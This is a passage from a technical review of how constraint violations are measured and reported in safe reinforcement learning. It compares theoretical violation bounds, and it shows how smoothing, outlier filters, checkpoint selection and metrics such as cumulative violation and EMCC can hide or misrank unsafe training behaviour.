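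Regularisation also moves the point where the system settles. Once the weight stops changing, the update above gives $J - d = \tau\lambda$, so a system with a positive weight settles slightly above the limit. If $\tau$ is 0.02 and the weight settles at 5, the expected cost stays 0.1 above the limit. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this permanent violation, but the swings take longer to die out. Müller and colleagues balanced these errors against the estimation errors and obtained a strong total of order $T^{13/14}$, or about $T^{0.93}$.

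Kitamura and colleagues reduced both the step size and the regularisation during training so that the policy converges to the best safe policy, not just near it. Their strong total is of order $T^{6/7}$. In an experiment with both settings fixed, the policy converged, but not to the best safe one. They plotted only one run but report similar results with other seeds.

#### Removing the slow penalty weight

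In October 2024 Stradi and colleagues reached order $\sqrt{T}$ without regularisation by replacing the slowly accumulating weight with a switch. After each episode, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost, erring low where data are scarce. If the estimate is within the limit, the weight is set to zero; otherwise it is set to a fixed maximum. That maximum is high enough that, apart from estimation errors, no unsafe policy can score better after the penalty than the best safe policy. Unsafe episodes therefore produce no gains that could offset losses elsewhere, so a standard bound on the penalised score yields a strong bound. The method requires knowing the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint, and the proof does not establish that the last policy converges.

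In February 2026, Zuo and colleagues reduced the violation total further, so that it grows only logarithmically with $T$. Their algorithm uses a stricter limit, with a safety margin that shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/6}$. In earlier proofs for the weak total, the sum of the margins could offset the sum of the errors. For the strong total, the margin has to cover the error in each episode separately, which it does after an opening period. The stricter limit lowers the reward, and the strong reward regret is of order $T^{5/6}$.

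A near-constant total may still be large. The proof allows the maximum possible violation in every episode of the opening period, whose length, by the formula, grows at least as the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by $10^{-5}$ because it was too conservative.

The orders are easier to compare by how many extra episodes each bound requires to halve the average violation. The table omits constants and logarithms.

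| Method | Strong violation total | Episodes needed to halve the average violation | Proof that the last policy converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (2020) | $\sqrt{T}$ | 4 times as many | No |
| Augmented Lagrangian (2023) | $\sqrt{T}$ | 4 times | No |
| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | $T^{13/14}$ | 16,384 times | Yes, to within an error that depends on the planned length of training |
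| Regularised, with shrinking settings (2024) | $T^{6/7}$ | 128 times | Yes |
| Primal-dual with a switched penalty (2024) | $\sqrt{T}$ | 4 times | No |
| Shrinking safety margin (2026) | Near-constant | 2 times | Yes |

More recent work focuses on the last policy because that is usually the one people deploy. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, extended the guarantees to large problems with a suitable mathematical structure. In small problems, they cut the number of episodes needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from order $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to $\varepsilon^{-6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes instead of 16,384. Lu and colleagues proved that the last policy of a simple regularised primal-dual method converges in order $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ updates. Their count excludes the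 episodes needed to explore an unknown environment, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

### The 2024 simulations

Müller and colleagues also compared the ordinary primal-dual method with their regularised version on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made reward and safety conflict because nothing makes a learner oscillate when it can easily satisfy the constraint. They ran each algorithm five times at each of six settings, with 4,000 episodes per run, and reported results for the setting with the best strong totals.

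The ordinary method kept crossing the limit until the end, while the regularised method's swings died down. Yet the ordinary method looked better on the weak measure. Its weak reward regret could be negative, because its policies earned more than the best safe policy while breaking the constraint. On the strong measure, the regularised method looked better. A comparison of two dual methods showed the same pattern.

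Müller and colleagues concluded from the costs of the individual policies that the ordinary method's strong total would keep growing in proportion to $T$, although it appeared to level off in the plots. They extrapolated from 4,000 episodes, which is reasonable because the swings showed no sign of shrinking.

Müller and colleagues also found that a larger step size made the ordinary method's swings faster but no smaller, while Stooke and colleagues got smaller swings by speeding up the penalty weight. The results probably differ because Müller and colleagues used the same step size for the policy and the weight. Speeding up both mostly makes the same cycle run faster, whereas speeding up only the weight reduces its lag behind the policy.

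The simulation shows that the two totals can rank algorithms in opposite orders, but not how often this happens in practice. The problem is tiny, and its design encourages oscillation. Müller and colleagues also chose the settings by experiment, because the benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear with the values from their theorem.

Zuo and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 states and five runs. The swings returned when they removed regularisation from their method. But the regularised method of Kitamura and colleagues also oscillated and accumulated violations when the limit was uncertain, a case it was not designed for. A proof of eventual convergence does not guarantee that the swings will die out before an experiment ends.

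### What a small strong total leaves open

Unlike a weak total of zero, a strong total bounds the number of episodes that can use bad policies. If the strong total is $R$, at most $R/\varepsilon$ episodes can use a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more, because each of them adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the sum. Müller and colleagues made this point in their 2023 paper. With a strong total of 5,000, at most 500 episodes can be 10 or more over the limit, and the alternating learner has exactly 500. At most 50 can be 100 or more over.

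The proven bounds are often too high to be useful at realistic training lengths. For a problem the size of the 2024 simulation, the main term in the violation bound of Stradi and colleagues is about $7{,}000\sqrt{T}$, even if every hidden constant and logarithm equals 1. The violation in one episode there cannot exceed 5, so the total cannot exceed $5T$. The bound falls below $5T$ only after about two million episodes. Real performance may be much better, as it was in the simulations, but then the evidence for safety comes from the experiment, not the theorem. The bounds also hold only with high probability. If that probability is 95%, up to one run in 20 could exceed the bound, and the theorem does not limit by how much.

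The total also does not show when the violations happen. Consider a learner whose policy has an expected cost of 125 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later perfect square, and meets the limit of 25 in all other episodes. After a million episodes it has had 1,000 violations of 100 each. Its strong total is 100,000, or $100\sqrt{T}$, which is the best order in the table apart from the near-constant one. The spikes never stop or shrink, but they do become rarer. Around the millionth episode they are about 2,000 episodes apart, so a test of the final policy would almost certainly miss them.

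Kitamura and colleagues therefore proved a stricter property called Uniform-PAC (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). With high probability, for every $\varepsilon$ at once, only finitely many episodes have a violation larger than $\varepsilon$, even if training never ends. This rules out the perfect-square learner, but the bound on the number of such episodes grows as $\varepsilon^{-7}$, so it is enormous when $\varepsilon$ is small.

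Researchers who compute a strong total from training logs also need to remove the negative terms before averaging anything. If one run of the alternating learner is at 35 whenever another is at 15, each run has a strong total of 5,000, but their mean curve stays at 25 and has a strong total of zero.

The strong total still averages over episodes, because $J_t$ is the expected cost of a policy. The earlier policy, which costs 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth, has an expected cost of 10. This is below the limit of 25, so the policy adds nothing to the strong total, however long the system uses it. Yet about 100 of every 1,000 episodes will exceed the limit by 75, so a total that counts the excess in each episode would be about 7,500. If a researcher first averaged the costs over epochs of 30 episodes, fewer than one epoch in 100 would exceed the limit, and nearly all of that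 excess would disappear.

Counting actual episodes would expose these rare disasters, but any policy whose cost sometimes exceeds 25 would then add to the total indefinitely, even if it satisfies the constraint on average. An algorithm that settled on such a policy could not keep the total growing more slowly than $T$, so guaranteeing slower growth would require a stricter constraint than a limit on the mean.

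## What papers and software report

A reader needs the unsmoothed cost record of every run to calculate a strong violation total or count the episodes that went over the limit. Papers usually publish only curves and a table of averages, and many leave out how they smoothed or averaged the data.

### Surveys of learning curves

Huang and colleagues compared the learning curves in about a dozen influential reinforcement-learning papers published between 2015 and 2021. They found no agreement on any part of the curves' design and almost no explanations for the choices. Three papers did not state whether the vertical axis showed the return during training or in separate tests. Only one described its smoothing precisely. Two others mentioned smoothing but not the method, and Huang and colleagues suspected that two more had smoothed their curves without mentioning it.

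The shaded bands around the curves also meant different things. The last column of the table shows each kind of band for the earlier invented example, in which five runs had costs of 15, 15, 15, 15 and 55 in the same epoch, with a mean of 23.

| Meaning of the band | Papers | Top edge in the example (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum to maximum | 1 | 55 |
| One standard deviation | 2 | 40.9 |
| 95% bootstrap confidence interval for the mean | 1 | 39 |
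| Half a standard deviation | 1 | 31.9 |
| No band, or no explanation | 5 or 6 | 23 if there is no band |

All four kinds of band would cross the limit here, while a mean curve without a band would stay below it. Readers also need to know which kind of band is plotted. If the band runs from minimum to maximum, a top edge at 41 means the worst run had a cost of 41. If the band shows one standard deviation, the worst run in this example had a cost of 55 with the top edge at the same place.

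These counts are rough. Huang and colleagues picked the papers by hand for their influence, and none is about safety. They also listed the two papers that introduced the training algorithms TRPO and TD3 under both raw curves and smoothed curves. The survey is good evidence that even famous papers omit these details, but it can't show how often the whole field does.

Readers can rarely use the underlying data to fill in what the curves leave out. Huang and colleagues found that researchers usually share only the curves in their papers, and that six well-known software libraries publish summaries or graphs of their benchmark results without the raw numbers. One team wanted to compare a new version of the training system IMPALA with existing versions, but found only smoothed curves for them and had to run them again.

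*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) is a larger survey, covering 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 on teams of cooperating agents. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many left out how often they tested the policy during training and how many runs each test used. Without those two numbers, readers cannot work out how likely the tests were to catch a spike. Gorsane and colleagues also reanalysed data from a benchmark based on the game StarCraft. One algorithm beat another across all 14 scenarios, but the difference disappeared on a plausible selection of six. Leaving out some tasks can therefore change a conclusion even if every curve is accurate.

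*NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a review of machine-learning papers, found confidence intervals in only 32% of them, and none of those papers gave a source or derivation for the method used to calculate the intervals. There seems to be no comparable survey of safe reinforcement learning, so the only evidence there comes from individual papers, which can show what some researchers do but not what is typical.

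### Cost curves in safety papers

Some safety papers describe their curves well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) states that its cost curves are means over five seeds "without any smoothing". Averaging still removes four-fifths of the height of a spike in one run, but readers can allow for this because the paper describes the method.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), which tests a driving agent in a simulator, also states that its lines are means over seeds and its bands show one population standard deviation. The experiments use three seeds on the easy setting, five on the medium one and ten on the hard one. With three seeds, the population formula gives a band about 18% narrower than the usual sample formula. A spike in a single run appears in the mean line at a third of its height on the easy setting and a tenth on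 the hard one, so the hard setting can look calmer than it was.

A count of violations avoids these problems, but the result depends on when the counting starts. *CSPO* (2026), which introduces a new safe training algorithm, reports the share of epochs whose mean cost exceeds the limit, but only after the first 30% of training. In a run of 500 epochs, an algorithm could violate the limit in all of the first 150 and still have a violation frequency of zero. The later window is reasonable for comparing how steadily algorithms behave once they have learned something, and the paper also measures how long they take to recover from a violation.

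*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the number of violations in training and the point by which 90% of them had happened. From the second figure, readers can tell whether the violations happened mostly early or continued to the end, which they could not tell from the total alone. The paper gives these figures only for its own algorithm because, it says, the competing methods define the problem in a way that does not allow for violations. Readers therefore cannot compare the algorithm's violation count with those of the other methods.

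### A filter and a table in OmniSafe

*Case Study*, from the safe reinforcement-learning library OmniSafe, plots the distribution of episode costs over ten million training steps and five seeds, with a dashed line at the cost limit. Unlike a mean curve, these plots show what share of the distribution lies above the limit. For example, costs swing widely for the Lagrangian version of PPO and reach smaller extremes for the version that uses Stooke and colleagues' controller.

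However, the captions add that the plots leave out data points beyond three standard deviations. Suppose a share $q$ of the episodes each cost $H$ more than all the others, which have identical costs. The mean is then $qH$ above the ordinary cost, and the standard deviation is $H\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The filter removes the bad episodes if

$$(1-q)H > 3H\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

which simplifies to $q < 0.1$. The height $H$ cancels out. If fewer than one episode in ten is bad, the filter removes all the bad ones, however high their cost. In the earlier example, where four episodes out of 20,000 in the affected run cost 215 and the rest cost 15, the cut-off would be 23.5. The plot would contain no violation at all.

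Real training costs vary much more, which widens the standard deviation and raises the cut-off. With a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 45, the filter would keep an episode with a cost of 150 and drop one with a cost of 215. Readers of such a plot would see that violations happened, and roughly how often, but not how bad the worst ones were. This is awkward because the case study uses the maximum violation as one of its two measures of stability. OmniSafe discloses the filter in both captions but does not specify which data went into the standard deviation. Filters of this kind often just keep a plot readable, since a few extreme points can compress the rest of the plot.

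The case study appears on a separate copy of the project's documentation. At the documentation's main address, OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* presents training curves and a table of mean rewards and costs after ten million steps, and mentions no filter for the table. It also provides raw data and detailed logs. The filter therefore seems to apply to two figures, not to OmniSafe's whole benchmark.

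The table needs careful reading too. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards, the Lagrangian version of PPO has a cost of 21.72 ± 32.06. The mean is under the limit of 25, but the standard deviation proves that some of the values behind it were far above. If no value is negative and the highest is $M$, then the square of each value is at most $M$ times that value. Averaging over all values gives $m^2 + s^2 \le Mm$, where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation, so

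$$M \ge m + \frac{s^2}{m}.$$

Here the highest value must have been at least 69, or at least about 60 if OmniSafe used the small-sample formula on five values. The same check works on any published cost table that gives a standard deviation.

A standard deviation of zero can also mislead, because it can look like perfect control. OmniSafe includes a version of PPO that ends an episode once the episode's cost reaches the limit. On five of the eight navigation tasks, this version's cost is 25.00 ± 0.00, which means that every test used up its whole allowance of unsafe behaviour and then stopped.

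### Trimming first, then smoothing

*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines two of the steps described earlier, trimming and smoothing. Many of its experiments use 30 runs. The paper trims the runs by taking the interquartile mean at each time step, then smooths the resulting curve and both edges of its confidence interval with a moving average over 50 time steps. Its appendix documents all of this.

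The curves show reward, and trimming the runs is a sensible way to compare typical performance. A cost curve drawn this way could hide many brief spikes, because different runs can be discarded at each time step. All 30 runs could spike in turn, up to seven at once, without moving the curve.

The confidence interval can show a spike that the curve does not. Martinez and colleagues calculate the interval by drawing many random samples from the 30 runs, with repeats allowed. If seven runs spike together, some samples will contain more than seven spiking runs, which is too many for the trimming to remove, so the upper edge of the interval will jump. But the 50-step moving average then reduces a one-step jump to a fiftieth of its height.

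For another set of tasks, the same paper reports the share of runs that came close to the best performance. On one task with moving obstacles, the share was 83% for the new method and 73% for the old one. This measure reflects failed runs, and the same approach would work for cost.

### The last checkpoint and the best one

A training run produces hundreds or thousands of policies, and researchers usually report on one of them. Often the software makes the choice. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, describe three common rules:

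- **Last:** Keep the policy from the end of training. Stable Baselines3, a widely used library, does this by default.
- **Best in training:** Keep the policy with the highest average return over recent training episodes, as the libraries Sample Factory and RL Games do.
- **Best in separate tests:** Pause training at intervals, run some extra episodes and keep the policy with the highest average. Stable Baselines3 offers this as an option.

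The second rule uses an average over episodes from several successive policies. If a library averaged cost the same way, a single episode with very high cost would barely change the reported figure.

Echevarrieta and colleagues tested the three rules with PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 runs of each. They estimated the true return of every policy from 500 test starts. On Walker2d, the latest policy typically fell short of the best policy so far by 44% of the gap between that best policy and the run's average. Using separate tests to choose a policy gave a better one than keeping the last policy in about two-thirds of comparisons. When the last policy's shortfall was more than three-quarters of that gap, it gave a better one in every comparison except ties. The tests took five episodes each and increased the resources needed for training by about 20%.

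The last policy was still usually reasonable. In 20 of 21 combinations of task and training stage, its return was typically at least 75% of the way from the run's worst return to its best. Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend separate tests mainly because reporting the last policy understates what training achieved.

Their study covers only reward. The policy with the highest return may well break the cost limit, because unsafe shortcuts often increase return. Researchers can avoid this by considering only checkpoints whose test cost is under the limit, but some checkpoints will meet that condition by luck.

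Suppose a run has ten checkpoints, and at each one an episode has a one-in-ten chance of costing 300 and otherwise costs nothing. Every checkpoint then has an expected cost of 30, over the limit of 25. In a test of ten episodes, each checkpoint has a 35% chance of recording zero cost. If the tests are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one checkpoint will record zero, so a team that reported the test cost of its best checkpoint would almost always report zero.

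Selecting the best checkpoint also makes unstable algorithms look safer than they are. A run whose cost swings between 15 and 35 has many checkpoints at 15, so its best checkpoint can look as safe as one from a run that stays at 15 throughout. If papers reported the last checkpoint instead, the unstable run would fail at least some of the time.

The luck is easy to remove by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes. For each of ten seeds, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses a checkpoint using ten-episode tests, then runs it for another 1,000 episodes. In the example above, about 100 of the new episodes would have a cost of 300. The paper also reports the share of episodes with no violation at any step, the largest violation in all 10,000 episodes and the safety rate of the worst seed. These figures describe the chosen policies very well but don't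 show how unstable training was before the choice.

#### Thirty-two tasks in SafeBranch

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to do household tasks in a simulator without creating hazards such as a stove left on. It sets aside 32 of its 110 tasks with safety risks for evaluation, and uses those 32 both to choose a checkpoint and to report the results. The paper discloses this and follows the same procedure for every method it compares.

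The trained model completed nine of the 32 tasks safely (28.1%), compared with one (3.1%) for the untrained model and seven (21.9%) for a model trained only to imitate safe behaviour. The settings list only one training seed, 42, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a single-seed result "an anecdote".

A lead of two tasks could easily come from selection and chance. If ten checkpoints each had a true success rate of 20% and their results were independent, the best of them would complete about ten of the 32 tasks on average, or 31%. Checkpoints from the same run are similar, so the real effect of selection is probably smaller. The imitation model also benefited from selection.

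The improvement over the untrained model is much harder to explain away. It also appeared on two further sets of tasks that were not used to choose the checkpoint. Safe completion rose from 5.1% to 35.5% on 147 tasks with a distracting object added, and from 4.8% to 46.9% on 138 tasks with a different target object. The lead over imitation on these sets was only 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues' method clearly makes the model safer than the untrained model, but their results do not establish that it beats imitation.

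### When the final policy is enough

Researchers can reasonably defend reporting only the final policy. A robot that breaks a simulated plate harms nobody, and its users get only the final policy. Requiring researchers to report every violation in training could even discourage useful exploration in a simulator.

SafeBranch's training method, for example, requires violations. Lee and colleagues let the model make a mistake, rewind the simulator to the step that caused it, and have the model try a safer action from there. The model learns from the pair of actions, so a count of violations in training would mostly measure how much data they had collected.

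The defence no longer works when training happens on a real machine. OmniSafe's case study argues that violations in training deserve their own evaluation, because an important aim of the field is to let systems explore and learn safely. For physical robots, Lee and colleagues suggest that a human operator or a safety monitor could stop a dangerous action before the robot carries it out. The number of unsafe attempts would then matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues collected 753 pairs of unsafe and safer actions before filtering, and a monitor that caught 99% of that many unsafe actions would still miss seven or eight.

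Even in a simulator, an unstable training run suggests that the next one may be unstable too. If Yu and colleagues had stopped their Walker2d rerun, described earlier, at a random moment, they would have had about a 40% chance of ending with a policy that violated the limit. Anyone who retrains the system with a new seed or a different training length takes a similar risk. For a policy that won't change after release, fresh tests of the finished policy matter more than the training curve, because they can catch a bad result before release. But a system that keeps learning after release has no final checkpoint, and its users are exposed to every policy it produces as it learns.

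## Benchmark experiments in which safety measures disagree

Researchers who keep complete training records can calculate several safety measures from the same runs, and the measures often rank the algorithms differently. An algorithm can break the limit often, stay over it for a long time or exceed it by a lot, and most measures capture only one or two of these.

### Similar final costs after very different training

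Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested seven safe training algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks. Their simulator runs on graphics processors, so they could afford ten runs of 500 million steps for each algorithm and task. They judged the final policies by their mean cost over 128 test episodes, with a limit of 25. For four of the algorithms they also measured violations during training. If $C(t)$ is the mean episode cost after $t$ steps, $d$ the limit and $T$ the length of training, the cumulative violation is

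$$V = \frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max(0,\; C(t) - d)\, dt .$$

This measure is the strong violation total divided by the limit and by the length of training. A value of 0 means the mean cost never exceeded the limit. With a limit of 25, a value of 0.5 means the mean cost exceeded the limit by an average of 12.5, counting safe periods as zero.

In one task, a human-shaped robot has to walk without breaking a speed limit. All four algorithms finished under the cost limit of 25, with final costs between 3.1 and 19.3, but three had exceeded it during training. The worst was P3O, which raises a penalty on cost while the policy violates the limit and lowers it otherwise. Its cumulative violation was above 1, meaning that its average excess over training was larger than the limit itself. The penalty starts at 0.01 and needs 49 increases of 10% to reach 1, which may explain part of the overshoot. P3O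 also gained reward faster than the other three on average across the tasks. A table of final results omits both this faster learning and the violations that accompanied it.

Final cost and cumulative violation can rank two algorithms in opposite orders. On the walking task, the plain Lagrangian version of PPO finished with a cost of 12.0, and the version with Stooke and colleagues' controller finished with 14.3. The plain version looks slightly safer by final cost, but the version with the controller had lower cumulative violation on every task where either algorithm broke the limit.

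A total of zero violations does not always show that a safety method works. The fourth algorithm, FOCOPS, never exceeded the limit on the walking task, but it had barely learned to walk, with a final reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for the Lagrangian version of PPO. On two other tasks no algorithm ever exceeded the limit, and even PPO without any constraint finished below it, so those tasks do not test the safety methods.

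The total also doesn't show whether a run exceeded the limit slightly for a long time or greatly for a short time, so a reader needs the curve as well. PPO's cost on the walking task was 1,153 without a constraint, so an average excess of 25 could mean that a run spent half its time at a cost of 75, or about 2% of its time at the unconstrained level.

These totals also do not transfer well between benchmarks. Tomilin and colleagues trained the Lagrangian version of PPO on closely matched Ant tasks in their own simulator and in Safety-Gymnasium. The final reward was about the same in both, and the cost settled around 25, but the overshoot was smaller in their simulator. The two set-ups handle physical contact differently and use different code for PPO.

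### A total can hide a spike too

In the invented example from earlier, one run of 1,000 epochs has a single bad epoch with a mean cost of 55. This exceeds the limit of 25 by 30, so the cumulative violation is 30 / (1,000 × 25) = 0.0012. A run with a constant cost of 25.03 would have the same value. A table with two decimal places would show 0.00 for both.

The spike still nearly disappears if the formula uses the cost of each episode instead of the epoch mean. The four bad episodes exceed the limit by 190 each, or 760 in all, and 760 / (20,000 × 25) is 0.0015. This happens mainly because the formula divides by the length of training. If the team trained ten times as long without another violation, the value would fall to a tenth.

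Logging can shrink a spike in cost before the safety measure is calculated. Tomilin and colleagues recorded cost once per million steps, the length of 500 full episodes of the walking task.

### How often, how long and how far

The cumulative violation is a product of simpler quantities. If a run has $N$ separate violations that last $L$ epochs on average, and the cost is $h$ above the limit on average during them, then over $E$ epochs

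$$V = \frac{N L}{E} \cdot \frac{h}{d} .$$

The first factor is the share of epochs over the limit. Yu and colleagues' Ant run, for example, exceeded the limit at 38.7% of updates, by an average of about 8, which gives 0.387 × 8 / 25, or about 0.12. A few long violations or many short ones could produce the same total.

*CSPO* reports the violation frequency described earlier (the share of unsafe epochs after the first 30% of training) and the time to safety, which is the average number of epochs from the start of a violation until the mean cost is back within the limit. The paper's algorithm, also called CSPO, is a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that acts only while the policy is over the limit. The correction is stronger where cost responds weakly to changes in the policy and weaker where a large step would overshoot.

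On Ant, CSPO averaged 122.6 violations per run and took 5.2 epochs to recover, while the Lagrangian version of PPO averaged 122.0 violations and took 14.0 epochs. These counts must refer to violating epochs, because 122 separate violations of 14 epochs each would not fit into a 500-epoch run. Dividing each count by the recovery time gives roughly 24 separate violations for CSPO and nine for PPO. CSPO therefore looks equal to PPO by the number of unsafe epochs, nearly three times better by recovery time, and nearly three times worse by the number of times it broke the limit. Their final costs, 24.5 and 24.3, are too close to show which was safer.

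On a real robot, both algorithms would have spent about the same time over the limit. CSPO's quick recovery would make it safer only if one long violation does more harm than several short ones, or if its violations were also smaller. Neither measure records how large the violations were.

CSPO has a clearer advantage on other tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it had 13.3 violating epochs and took 2.3 epochs to recover, compared with 83.2 and 20.7 for PPO. On Humanoid, however, CSPO led on neither measure. CUP had the fewest violating epochs (36.0), and APPO recovered fastest (4.2 epochs) but had 135.4 violating epochs.

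Having more violations can also lower the time to safety. A run with one violation of 20 epochs has a time to safety of 20. If it also had 19 violations of one epoch each, the average would drop to just under two. A violation that is still going on when training stops has no recovery time under the definition, although it may be the worst one.

#### The size of the violations

Zhang and colleagues describe oscillation as a widely recognised problem even for Lagrangian methods with a single penalty weight, and several recent papers propose ways to damp it. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) plots the penalty weight alongside the average violation, counting safe values as zero. In its comparison, adding a squared penalty made the weight steadier and brought the policy within the limit sooner.

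*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports both the violation rate and the average size of the violations during training, comparing active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) with Stooke and colleagues' PID controller. ADRC adjusts the penalty weight by continually estimating outside influences on the cost and compensating for them. Its target starts near the current cost and tightens gradually, so the method allows some early violations by design.

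The reported violation sizes fit the average costs only if safe periods count as zero, as they do in the cumulative violation. Dividing the violation size by the violation rate therefore gives roughly how far the cost exceeded the limit during violations. The table shows this for a task where a simulated car pushes a box. DDPG is a training algorithm that learns from stored past experience.

| Algorithm and controller | Violation rate | Average excess, all of training | Estimated excess while over the limit |
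|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 62.4% | 12.4 | 20 |
| PPO with ADRC | 42.2% | 11.7 | 28 |
| DDPG with PID | 52.4% | 7.3 | 14 |
| DDPG with ADRC | 47.4% | 2.9 | 6 |

With PPO, ADRC reduced the violation rate by a third but the average excess by only 6%, because the remaining violations were larger. With DDPG, ADRC left violations nearly as common as before but less than half as large. The PPO figures vary a lot between runs (the standard deviation of the excess with ADRC is 8.0), so the increase in size may be due to chance. The DDPG figures vary much less.

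An average cost within the limit can hide frequent violations. In a test of final performance on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the PID versions of PPO and TRPO had average costs of 22.4 and 21.3, both within the limit of 25. Their violation rates were 28% and 38%, so TRPO broke the limit more often despite its lower average cost. When ADRC replaced PID, the rates fell to 14% and 12%.

The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. All three figures match the reductions relative to PID for a single setting in a test of the controller's parameters on one task. In the main PPO comparison on that task, the reductions were 35%, 55% and 39%. These are still large, but the result depends at least as much on the setting as on the measure.

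### The longest unbroken stretch

Most of these measures start from the mean cost of an epoch. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, go back to the individual steps. They argue that staying in a dangerous area for a long time does more harm than a few brief visits, and that brief visits along its edge teach the system more about where the edge is. Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. The calculation has five steps:

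1. Choose a part of training. They use thirds, so that later improvement cannot mask an early problem.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken series of steps with a cost and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Take the highest of these values in each rollout, the batch of episodes that the system collects between updates.
4. Keep only the highest of the rollout values. In the published tables for Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this is the top tenth.
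5. Average the values that remain.

In an episode of 1,000 steps, twenty separate one-step contacts with a hazard give a value of 0.001 at the second step. A single 20-step contact gives 0.02, although the total cost is the same.

Eckel and colleagues ran five algorithms three times each on several tasks. One task, SafetyPointCircle1, rewards a small robot for moving in a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The table shows four of the algorithms. SAC, like DDPG, learns from stored experience. WCSAC is a version of SAC that, in this experiment, limits the average of the worst half of outcomes.

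| | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMCC, first third | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Cost rate, all of training | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Final cost (limit 25) | 74.7 | 13.2 | 182.4 | 92.7 |
| Final return | 19.8 | 35.5 | 57.5 | 1.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian incurred about twice as much cost per step as TRPO-Lagrangian, but its longest unsafe stretches late in training were shorter, at 21% of the episode compared with 58%. Eckel and colleagues conclude that TRPO-Lagrangian explored more dangerously. The returns suggest that this pattern probably arises because a robot that circles quickly collects many short violations, leaving the permitted area on every lap and soon coming back, while one that hardly moves may get stuck outside.

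Part of the difference comes from how the measure treats batches. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 20 episodes per rollout on this task, and the SAC methods collected one. The third step takes the maximum over the episodes in a rollout, which tends to be higher with 20 episodes than with one. Suppose that, for both kinds of algorithm, 1% of episodes have an unsafe stretch lasting 60% of the episode and the rest have one lasting 10%. With one episode per rollout, the top tenth of the values averages 0.15. With 20 episodes, 18% of rollouts contain a bad episode, so the top tenth averages 0.60, which is four times as high for the same behaviour.

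WCSAC can be compared more fairly with SAC-Lagrangian because both collected one episode per rollout. WCSAC's cost rate was a little over half that of SAC-Lagrangian, but its EMCC in the last third was three times as high. The two measures therefore do disagree, although three runs are too few to estimate well how large the disagreement usually is. In Tomilin and colleagues' experiments, a 95% confidence interval from three runs typically extended about 40% of the mean on either side.

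On this task and on Hopper, the EMCC for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO fell from each third of training to the next, so their longest violations came early. The window in *CSPO* leaves out most of the first third.

#### Can a safer score go with more total cost?

Whether a measure that ranks SAC-Lagrangian higher here measures safety depends on how harm builds up. Suppose an unsafe stretch of $L$ steps does harm in proportion to $L^p$. A hundred separate one-step violations then do 100 units of harm, and one ten-step violation does $10^p$. If $p$ is 1, harm is proportional to total cost, and the short violations are ten times worse. If $p$ is 2, the two are equal, and for any higher value the single long violation is worse. A motor that cools down between brief overloads might have a high $p$. For a robot that hits people, every contact does harm, so the hundred short violations are worse.

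EMCC is not enough by itself, even where long violations matter most. In the last third of training on SafetyPointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian had a better EMCC score than CPO, although CPO's cost rate was less than a sixth of SAC-Lagrangian's and CPO was the only one of the five algorithms to finish within the limit.

Eckel and colleagues' own test task, Circle2D, is an even clearer example. A point moves across a plane towards a target inside a circular forbidden region. Episodes last at most 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to go straight through the region and finished with a cost of 9, nearly twice the limit. Nine consecutive steps out of 50 are a stretch of 0.18, close to TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC of 0.19 in the last third. This was the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms, just below CPO's 0.20. SAC-LB, a version of SAC with a penalty that grows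 steeply near the limit, finished with a cost of 0 but had an EMCC of 0.56. Eckel and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. A low, stable EMCC with a cost that stays above the limit means the system has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

EMCC also ignores the size of the cost at each step, and a single safe step ends a stretch. If a robot spends 20 steps in a hazard, leaves for one step, and returns for another 20, its longest stretch is 20.

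### Episodes that end early

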